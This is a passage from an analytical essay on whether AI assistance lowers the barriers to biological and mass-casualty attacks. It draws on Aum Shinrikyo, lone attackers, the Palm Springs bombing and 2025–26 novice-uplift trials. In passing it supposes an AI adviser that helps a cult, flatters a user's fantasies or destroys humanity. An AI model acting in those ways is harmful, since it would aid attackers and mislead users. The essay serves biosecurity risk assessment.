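Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, thinks that Aum's difficulties were typical. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) argues that biological weapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. In the more recent *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she writes that people have warned since the 1980s that each new biological technology would let untrained people make weapons, and that the warnings about AI are the latest example.

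Her main comparison is with the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory had trained staff and the backing of a superpower, but it took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, it took three more years of experiments to adapt the process to the equipment, expertise and conditions at Stepnogorsk, and the result differed from the original. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which also studies a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, similarly concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough to make a militarily useful weapon.

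Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains this by distinguishing the tacit knowledge held by individuals, teams and organisations. An individual has personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which another person can pick up only by working alongside them for a long time. A team has communal knowledge that no single member has in full, and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation has habits of work and reasoning that help or hinder learning. No one person can have all of this. A weapons programme also has to fit many stages together, so success at one stage can be wasted at the next. This is especially hard in secret programmes, because the precautions that hide them also stop people from learning from each other.

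The Soviet example is good evidence that written instructions were not enough, even for professionals. Its implications for AI are less clear. The visiting scientists could answer questions as problems came up and demonstrate techniques in person. An AI system can answer questions but can't give physical demonstrations. Nobody at Stepnogorsk tried relying only on telephone advice from the Russian institute, so we don't know whether that would have been enough.

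SecureBio's scientists think the whole argument overstates how much protection laboratory inexperience provides. In their October 2026 essay, Jia and colleagues describe several skills that fall between the techniques novices learn in days or weeks and the troubleshooting that takes years to learn. Learning to carry out a whole procedure or recognise a common fault takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone, and that 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter a competition to engineer living things.

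These numbers show that basic skills are common, but not that they are enough for misuse. Jia and colleagues claim that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. They have good reason not to publish that route, but without it outsiders cannot check the most important step in their case. The students in the competition also have teachers, can order supplies openly, and don't have to hide what they are doing.

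Both sides of the dispute can use Aum as evidence, so the case doesn't settle it. The cult's members had far more than a beginner's training and still failed, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect. But part of what they lacked was expert judgement, including the sense to check what they had before making more of it, and a good adviser can put much of that into words. Olvera's essay in *Tacit Knowledge* uses Aum to show how hard biology is, but a reader commented that the cult was a case of "freakish incompetence" that others might not repeat. Bleek attributes the cult's struggles about equally to its own bungling and to the inherent difficulty of the task.

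### What a tireless expert adviser would change

An AI adviser with the knowledge of a good specialist, endless patience and no objection to the work would have helped Aum most with judgement. A competent adviser would have asked repeatedly, from the start, for evidence that the product worked. It might also have talked Asahara out of the earthquake machines, which would have been worse for everyone else, because the time and money that the cult wasted on fantasies did no harm. But an adviser that flattered its user could have made the cult's judgement even worse by encouraging the fantasies and explaining away the failed tests.

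An AI adviser would also have eased the conflict between keeping the plot secret and getting skilled help. Asahara could have got specialist advice in any field without telling another person about the plot, which may be the most worrying change. But the company running the AI might have noticed the plot if it was monitoring for misuse, and the AI could not have bought supplies without leaving a trail.

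It is harder to judge whether AI would have improved the cult's management. An AI system has no career in the cult and no fear of being killed, so it could have told Asahara that his favourites were incompetent. But he might not have listened, since a leader who believes that he is the only fully enlightened person alive is unlikely to defer to a computer, and obedient followers would still have carried out his orders. An AI system that followed the whole project might have helped with the problem Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes of fitting the stages together, since it could remember what every member had done and notice where the pieces did not match. But it could know only what members told it or what instruments recorded, and teams have some communal knowledge that no member is aware of having.

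The adviser would have only partly made up for a lack of practical skill. It could have explained a fault once someone described it, but a beginner often doesn't notice the detail that matters. Better cameras and models could reduce this problem, since an AI system that watches someone work does not have to rely on their description. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that even perfect instructions need adjusting to the place where people use them. A laboratory trial in 2025 tried to measure how much AI helps beginners at the bench.

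An adviser would have done little to protect Aum from the police, except perhaps by shortening the project and so giving them less time to act. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of her hope in this kind of pressure. She argues that inspections can set a secret programme back even when they catch nobody, because people stop work, move equipment and destroy documents. Export controls also help, since they force a programme to combine materials and equipment from different suppliers that may not work well together. Both measures would still work against a group with excellent advice.

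Automated laboratories could matter more than better advice because they might also do the handwork. Olvera describes drug companies' robotic systems that already reproduce some of the small judgements an experienced scientist makes without thinking. Experts still have to calibrate each system for each new task, so a beginner could not simply use one. But even the most sceptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make this expertise available to others. In *AI and bio threat assessments*, Vogel mentions concern about "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for customers who send instructions online. Vogel, who has long emphasised the role of tacit knowledge in weapons work, still considers AI-assisted biological weapons a distant possibility.

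Hiring a contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, would bring back the risk of exposure that an AI adviser removes, because the laboratory has staff, records and a reputation to lose. Olvera argues that no legitimate laboratory would do the most dangerous parts of the work, so a customer who got help with one part would still have to do the rest. In a footnote, Olvera says this assumes proper regulation, which is not yet in place. If automated laboratories spread before the rules do, the main safeguard will be their owners' willingness to ask what customers are making.

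### One programme and its members

A single case cannot show how often such programmes succeed. By the usual 5% standard in statistics, one failure does not rule out even a 95% success rate. Danzig and his co-authors make a similar point when they say that the world is playing Russian roulette with groups like this and that some of the chambers are loaded (quoted in CNAS, 2011). They also treat Aum's failures as a warning, because the cult kept trying after accidents and botched attacks until some of its attacks killed people.

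The case does show that a rich, determined group with several years and lenient police can fail completely with biological weapons. It also shows that some capable people want mass murder. Amodei expects people like Endo and Tsuchiya to have too much to lose, but they gave up their careers for a man who wanted to start Armageddon. Asahara does not quite fit Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, since he expected his own followers to survive, but that made him no less dangerous to everyone else.

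Few of the cult's members had joined to kill. Most never knew about the weapons, and roughly a dozen people in the inner circle committed the crimes. Their crimes escalated in stages, and each one made it harder for those involved to stop. In 1988 they covered up a follower's accidental death, and the next year they strangled his friend, who knew about it and wanted to leave. Later in 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of cult members, along with his wife and baby son.

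Nakagawa had been a doctor for little more than a year when he took part in the Sakamoto murders, which left him nervous and depressed. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night. When Danzig's team asked him about twenty years later whether the violence that followed had troubled him, he answered, "Unfortunately, no." If Asahara had had an AI system to supply medical and scientific knowledge, he might not have needed to condition Nakagawa to accept violence. Without Asahara, though, Nakagawa would probably have gone on being a doctor even if he had the same AI system.

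## What lone attackers have done and what they have wanted

A lone attacker usually lacks the money, laboratories and staff that Aum Shinrikyo had. The writer Kevin Kelly, whom Hanson quoted against Bostrom, believes this limits how many people a lone attacker can kill, and that technology has never changed that limit. His essay *Myth of the Lone Villain*, posted on his blog The Technium in 2012 and since revised to take account of AI, offers as a "theorem" that an individual's power to kill others has not increased over time.

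Kelly's evidence is informal. He asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill unaided, and they said several hundred, with old methods such as arson as well as new ones such as drones. He checked Wikipedia's long list of rampage killers and found nobody who had killed more than 100 people. He also could not find any other example of one person killing more than hundreds.

Some well-known cases from the past 150 years fit this ceiling. The figures leave out the attackers themselves.

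| Attack | Method | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Bremerhaven quay, 1875 | Bomb in a ship's cargo | About 80 |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | Anthrax sent by post | 5 |
| Daegu subway, South Korea, 2003 | Arson | 192 |
| Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | Bomb and guns | 77 |
| Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | Deliberate air crash | 149 |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Rifles | 60 |

Daegu and Germanwings are well above the 100 deaths in Kelly's list, but neither reached 200. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, but the bomber, Timothy McVeigh, had an accomplice. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, which Kelly counts as at most 150 deaths per attacker.

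Six famous cases are not a proper sample, so they cannot show that the ceiling has stayed the same for 2,000 years. Kelly gives no death tolls from antiquity, though someone in ancient Rome could plausibly have burned down a crowded building or sunk a ship.

The anthrax letters killed five people, the lowest toll in the table, although the sender probably had more expertise than any other attacker listed. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence could not by itself prove where the anthrax came from. Amodei cites Ivins as one of the rare people who had both the skill and the motive. But whoever sent the letters may not have wanted many deaths, since the first batch included advice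 to take an antibiotic. We can therefore infer little from the death toll about how many people someone with that training could have killed.

### Why one person needs others

Kelly argues that the ceiling exists because killing many people at once is complicated and takes many people, and the more people a project needs, the more resistance it meets. He estimates that the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, killed roughly one person for each person involved, and certainly no more than ten for each. He doubts that a rogue scientist could make a deadly disease alone, partly because the scientist would have to keep testing it without killing himself or his family.

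The Germanwings crash shows a gap in the argument about resistance. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and flew the airliner into the French Alps. The captain couldn't get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after September 11 to keep hijackers out. Lubitz relied on the thousands of people who had built the aircraft, trained him and run the airline, but none of them could object to a plan they didn't know about.

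The calculation for the atomic bomb has a different weakness. It counts everyone who worked on the first bombs, but later bomb-makers did not have to repeat all of that work. Expertise that an AI system has learned is even easier to reuse, because the ten-thousandth user needs no more effort to get it than the first.

Kelly accepts that cheap superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need, solving the technical problems and perhaps even earning the money. He answers that society can use the same AI to identify and block the villain. That may be true, but it replaces his original claim, that one person can't kill thousands, with the claim that somebody will stop anyone who tries. The new claim depends on defenders acting in time, which is harder against a disease than against most other weapons.

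The historical ceiling is therefore weak evidence about a world in which AI can do the collaborators' work. It would still hold for plans that, like Aum's, need people to do physical work as well as give advice. It would also hold to some extent if AI systems reliably refused to help, since that would hinder an attacker in the same way as a colleague's refusal.

### Who would want to destroy the world?

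The philosopher Émile Torres has complained that researchers study dangerous technologies in detail but lump their possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". In Torres's *Agential Risks* (2016), the test is a doomsday button that everyone on Earth can reach. Torres asks who would press it, or do something nearly as bad, and lists five types:

- **Superintelligence.** An AI system might destroy humanity in pursuit of its own goals, without any human wanting it to.
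- **Idiosyncratic actors.** These are people with private grievances, such as school shooters. Torres thinks this type may have the most potential members.
- **Ecoterrorists.** Some might want to save the biosphere by getting rid of humanity, or of industrial civilisation.
- **Religious terrorists.** The most worrying are those who believe that the world must end before God can save it.
- **Rogue states.** A state is unlikely to want extinction, but one that came to rule the world could do permanent damage to civilisation.

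A shorter article by Torres, *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the aim of morality is to minimise suffering. On some versions of this view, painlessly ending all life would be a good deed, because nobody would be left to suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection in 1958.

To want human extinction, a person must want everyone else to die and be willing to die too. This rules out most terrorists. The Irish Republican Army, for example, wanted a united Ireland, which it could not have achieved by killing everyone there. Torres found no notable group that met both conditions. Members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997 but did not try to kill the rest of humanity.

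The second dimension of the classification in Torres (2023), *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, covers four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Someone can have one of these goals without the others. Kaczynski wanted to bring down industrial society, and deaths were a means or a side effect. The two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 wanted a spectacular massacre. They killed 13 people, but Torres notes that if their largest bombs had worked, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died. That would have been mass-casualty harm, but nowhere near extinction.

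Torres thinks that the Columbine killers would probably have pressed a doomsday button. This is a guess. Imagining such a button is a good way to ask what people want, but it is a poor way to predict what they will do, because pressing a button takes a second, whereas a weapons project takes months, during which the person may lose interest, quarrel with a friend or fall in love.

### The study of existential terrorism

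In *Existential Terrorism* (European Journal of Risk Regulation, 2023), Kallenborn and Ackerman considered whether terrorists could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity, but they find it reassuring that this would be difficult to do alone. A group's members would usually have to share the wish to do it, and only a few ideologies could make them want it. The three they consider most plausible are the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism.

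Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause disaster. A direct or indirect attack on humanity would take extraordinary skill. Sabotage would take much less, but it would matter only at certain moments, such as when engineers were about to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Ordinary terrorism could also contribute unintentionally, for instance if governments became so preoccupied with it that they neglected a greater danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the chance that terrorists will cause such a disaster as "extremely low", at least in the near and medium term.

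They reached this judgement by reasoning through the routes, and they call their ranking preliminary. Much of the ranking depends on how much skill and how many people an attack would need, and they say AI might lower those barriers considerably. If one person with AI could do the work of a group, it would no longer matter that few ideologies can unite a group around extinction. Their conclusion applies only to extinction and global collapse, but they have little doubt that terrorists with biological weapons could cause mass casualties.

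### Counting attacks and extrapolating deaths

Hadshar (2022), in *How big are risks from non-state actors?*, estimated how common terrorism is by dividing the population by the average number of attacks per year in the Global Terrorism Database from 2010 to 2019. She found about one attack a year for every 700,000 people worldwide, and about one for every three million in a group of rich Western countries. Rates for particular groups varied widely. Northern Irish nationalists had about 60 attacks per million people a year, while environmentalists in Britain and the United States had fewer than 0.1. Hadshar warns against treating these rates as a ranking, because she chose groups for which she could find data and the groups aren't defined in comparable ways.

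In a world of eight billion people, her global rate comes to about 11,000 terrorist attacks a year. Most of them kill nobody, and very few attackers want to kill everyone. Bostrom guesses that at least one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people, nearly as many as there are terrorist attacks in a year. The two numbers measure different things, since a person can hold a wish for decades without acting on it, but Bostrom's guess still looks high as an estimate of how many people would go through with it. If one attack in 10,000 came from someone who wanted to kill everyone, there would still be about one such attack a year.

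Narrower definitions give lower rates. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, put the number of new global jihadist terrorists in the West at about three per 100 million people a year.

Vasco Grilo estimated the yearly probability of a terrorist attack causing human extinction by fitting 111 types of statistical distribution to deaths from past attacks, measured as a share of the world's population, and extrapolating from them. He later described the probability as "astronomically low" in Grilo (2024), *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, which applies similar methods to wars and other conflicts from 1400 to 2000.

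In the later analysis, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. The median yearly probability of extinction from conflict was zero, but some curves put it at 5% or more. Grilo rejects such a high figure because it would have given humanity only about a one-in-28-trillion chance of surviving those six centuries. He prefers a type of curve that statisticians often use for rare extremes, fitted only to the deadliest years. His result varies more than ten-million-fold with the number of years included, from about one in 110 billion a year with the 32 deadliest to roughly one in 8,000 with nearly half of all the years.

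Grilo argues that the most extreme years of conflict are the best guide to anything more extreme. Weapons improved greatly between 1400 and 2000, he adds, yet the worst conflicts did not come to look like steps towards extinction. He concludes that anyone who expects a break with that pattern needs extraordinary evidence. That is a reasonable demand of people who forecast extinction. But the largest killings of those centuries required armies and governments, so the data cannot show what would happen if individuals could kill on that scale without them.

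Extrapolation is more reliable for attacks close in size to those that have already happened. The September 11 attacks killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest terrorist event, so anyone who had treated the previous record as a ceiling would have been wrong. Yet Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, calculated an 11–35% chance of at least one attack that large since 1968, which makes it unlikely but not extraordinarily so. Even that estimate has a wide range, and an attack that killed a million people would be more than 300 times as deadly as September 11.

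Averages can mislead for the same reason. A writer at Slate Star Codex recalls a graph that made terrorism in the West look trivial, until someone pointed out that it began the day after the last major attack. He remarks that with some distributions, only the outliers matter. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that any estimate of its likelihood is deeply uncertain, because extinction would require events that have been very improbable or have never happened.

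Records of past attacks may also leave out the people who matter most. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) that someone who wants humanity to end in order to prevent suffering might see no point in killing a few hundred people. Such a person would not appear in terrorism statistics until killing everyone seemed possible. This is a weakness in every estimate based on past attacks. Kaufman's argument is also hard to test because, if it is right, these people will have done nothing so far.

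### Would they choose to do it?

Amodei thinks the best objection is that disturbed loners might not be interested in a biological attack, even if AI could guide them through it. The project could take months, and Amodei suspects that most such people lack the patience. The attacker might also catch the disease. An outbreak would not fulfill military fantasies, and it is hard to aim at the people the attacker hates.

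The lone attackers in the table give this objection some support. Most of them used methods that brought immediate, visible results, and many killers have a particular enemy in mind. Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder whom Torres discusses, is an extreme example. After a long zoning dispute with his town, he armoured a bulldozer and spent more than two hours knocking down buildings in 2004. Some residents believed he had tried not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died. A weapon that killed strangers on another continent would not have helped him settle that dispute.

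A lack of patience is a less convincing explanation, because some lone killers are evidently patient, even if most are not. Anders Behring Breivik prepared his attacks in Norway for years, Kaczynski kept up his bombings for 17 years, and the Columbine killers built 99 explosive devices. AI could also reduce the patience an attack requires by working through long tasks on its own, although somebody would still have to do the physical work.

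Amodei replies that relying on attackers' preferences is "very flimsy protection". It would fail if even one person simply wanted to kill as many people as possible. Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used AI in planning, though not with biology. Ideologically motivated terrorists have shown that they will work for a long time on an attack, as the September 11 hijackers did. Amodei also fears that advances in biology could let attackers target people of a particular ancestry, which would remove one reason not to use biological weapons.

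Amodei says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries that the chances add up over millions of people and several years. The objection therefore affects the attempt rate in the formula at the start of the argument. If only one would-be killer in a hundred found this method attractive, the expected number of attacks would fall a hundredfold, but not to zero. Nobody has measured that fraction, so neither Amodei nor his critics can say how much protection it offers.

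### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and detonated it, according to an affidavit described by the US Department of Justice. He was the only person who died. Four people were reported injured (Hernandez, *FBI says primary suspect in California fertility clinic bombing likely died*, 2025). The clinic was closed at the time (Inquirer, *Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber described as 25-year-old 'nihilist'*, 2025).

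Bartkus's motive seems to have come from an unusually extreme form of anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into the world. Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* attributes the attack partly to efilism, whose followers think that life involves so much suffering that it should end altogether. Most anti-natalists simply don't have children. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote that no violent group or individual had yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism as a platform, but Bartkus came close to doing so less than two years later.

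Bartkus bombed a single, symbolic building, though someone who believes that nobody should exist might be expected to want everyone dead. He may have lacked the means for a larger attack, or he may never have wanted one. The case shows that someone with this kind of belief will kill himself and endanger strangers for it, but not that Bartkus would have spent months on a weapon meant to end humanity.

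The evidence about AI is similarly limited. Prosecutors said records from an AI chat program showed that in January 2025, about four months before the bombing, Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosives, the Long Beach Post reported. The records don't establish that the answers helped him make a more powerful bomb than he could have made using a search engine or a book.

He also had human help, so he was not strictly a lone attacker. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, a Seattle-area man, with sending him large amounts of explosive ingredients. Park died in custody that June. According to the complaint, Park had begun buying one of the ingredients in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investigators found handwritten notes about explosives in his home. Park stayed with Bartkus for about two weeks, and relatives told investigators that the two were "running experiments"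 in the garage. The family did not alert the authorities, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025).

Kelly expects a would-be killer to meet resistance when he looks for helpers, but Bartkus and Park met in online anti-natalist forums, where it was easy to find someone who already shared their views.

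## The 2025 laboratory trial of novices using AI

Guy Bartkus's chat records cannot show how he would have done without AI. An experiment can answer that kind of question by giving AI to some people and not to others. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, did this with 153 novices in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported that 5.2% of the people with AI and the internet completed the main tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. A gap that small could easily be chance. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.)

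Previous laboratory trials were tiny. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of how much AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) work. It lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants.

### How the trial worked

Most participants were undergraduates. Half were in fields related to biology and about a third in other sciences, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

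The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other group's computers blocked all AI, including AI summaries in search engines.

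The trial had five tasks: a warm-up, three core tasks and a follow-up measurement. Together they represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce unaided and so is safer to study. Core task 1 was mostly careful routine work over many days. Core task 2 began with planning that needed only a computer. Participants had to pass core task 1 before attempting core task 3.

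Hong and colleagues registered the design before the trial began, with completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. They registered the statistical analysis later, but before they knew who was in which group. Registration matters because a team that can choose its main result afterwards will usually find something impressive to report. The people judging the work didn't know who had used AI. Two couriers collected samples labelled with code numbers, and staff mixed the two groups' samples before testing them. The team lowered the pass mark for core task 3 after the trial, but before learning who was in which group.

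### Nine successes

Only nine of the 153 people completed all three core tasks. The rates for the separate tasks are from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Core task 1 | 69% | 55% |
| Core task 2 | 16% | 18% |
| Core task 3 | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up measurement | 10% | 7% |
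| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference on core task 1 came closest to significance, and people with AI also passed that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap on that task was wider (80% with AI against 63% without) and statistically significant. However, excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike, and testing several tasks in two ways can be expected to produce an occasional significant result by chance.

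The AI group also got further through the tasks it didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 86% probability that AI helped at all. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had succeeded.

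Participants who passed one core task tended to pass the others. If passing core task 2 were unrelated to passing core task 3, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks, by a rough calculation from the table. The actual rates were two to three times as high. This supports the earlier warning about multiplying the success rates of an attack's separate steps.

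### What so few successes can rule out

Hong and colleagues found that the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI having cut people's chances of success by about three quarters or having multiplied them by 2.6. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have missed a real doubling, so its finding of "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

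The trial is much better evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million, by a simple binomial calculation that is not from either paper. The same method rules out a true rate above roughly 13% at the usual 95% standard.

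The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters expected 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but the experts may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After hearing the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A fivefold difference in laboratory success would therefore have little more than doubled their original estimate, presumably because so much else has to happen before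 an outbreak.

### Why benchmarks had suggested more

The forecasters had some reason to expect more. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's co-authors recalled in an essay for the AI evaluation group METR (2026). The questions were a benchmark, a standard test for AI. Active Site compares scoring well on benchmarks to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't show how well someone will drive.

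In most biology benchmarks, experts write the questions in technical language and the model answers them. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice something has gone wrong, describe it, decide whether the AI's answer makes sense, and then carry out its advice by hand. A trial tests all of these steps together. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of talent and patience, so a large difference between them would almost certainly be due to the AI.

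Many participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped when an experiment failed. Still, heavier users of AI did no better on core task 1 than lighter users. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after seeing it done. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI lost some confidence in it, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

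When models scored below experts on benchmarks, a company could use the results to argue that its model was safe to release. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score doesn't show whether a model is safe. The METR essay recommends running large trials about twice a year to check what the scores mean in practice. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running.

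### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

One interpretation of the trial was that AI had given people written knowledge but not the tacit knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo's scientists had lacked. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, offered another explanation for the poor results on core task 2. They compared the AI group's laboratory notebooks with its AI conversations, concentrating on a planning stage that required no practical skill.

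Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 went forward from this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked in their last attempts. Another 27 had made the wrong choices, and four had chosen the wrong approach. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right choices, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had kept several options open and that some then used the wrong ones. Since only 12 completed the task, the original count made it look as if the other 44 had failed in the practical work.

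If only those 29 count, practical work succeeded in 12 of 29 cases, or 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure, since people with bad plans might have failed at the practical stage anyway. It also seems too high because people who planned well were probably more careful in general, and because someone who failed with a good plan and then switched to a bad one would count as a planning failure. Even so, 17 people with workable plans did not succeed, so practical skill was still a problem.

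The reanalysis nevertheless changes what the trial implies about future AI, because future models could stop giving wrong answers, even though they couldn't do the physical work for anyone. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often made errors on this task. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group, but was right about as often.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested models from 2026 and found that they no longer made several of the mistakes that had set participants back. The newer models also handled badly written questions much better, which matters because novices often don't know the right terms. As a best case, suppose that all 60 people had received a workable plan and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have completed core task 2, or 32% of the AI group, double the actual rate. No one has observed this calculated rate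 in a laboratory. A better plan would also not have helped people who failed core task 3.

The result on core task 1 weakens the case for relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be hard because beginners normally learn such work from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with no teacher and no AI. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up basic technique quickly. The much lower success rates on the other core tasks show that basic technique isn't enough for everything.

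### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the trial, found a far larger effect. ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer.) In this study, 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

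The study had two groups of participants and eight sets of tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered multiple-choice and written questions for two months, switching between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the fourfold increase in accuracy was from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong. But the questions were hard. Experts average only about 22% on one of the task sets, the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had to answer each question within 15 to 30 minutes and without AI, while the novices had ample time.

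The AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In a test on a computer, the AI can do nearly all the work, and a novice may do best by copying its answer. The novices in Active Site's laboratory could not hand over their work to the AI in this way.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment was also less controlled. Participants knew whether they were supposed to have AI, as in the laboratory trial, and the researchers couldn't be certain that nobody used it secretly. A few people found some of the questions online. These problems seem too small to explain a fourfold difference, but they make the exact number less reliable.

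*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site's trial tested novices, so it could have missed the people AI helps most.

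### The distance from a test to an attack

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. His *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how much the usual measurements differ from an estimate of real danger. The results of Active Site's trial differ considerably from such an estimate, and could overstate or understate the danger.

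The participants did not have to set up a laboratory, buy supplies or hide their work, as an attacker would. The tasks were separate, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project, and the organisers had simplified some of them. Hong and colleagues caution that success in the trial does not show that a person could set up a working laboratory or finish such a project independently.

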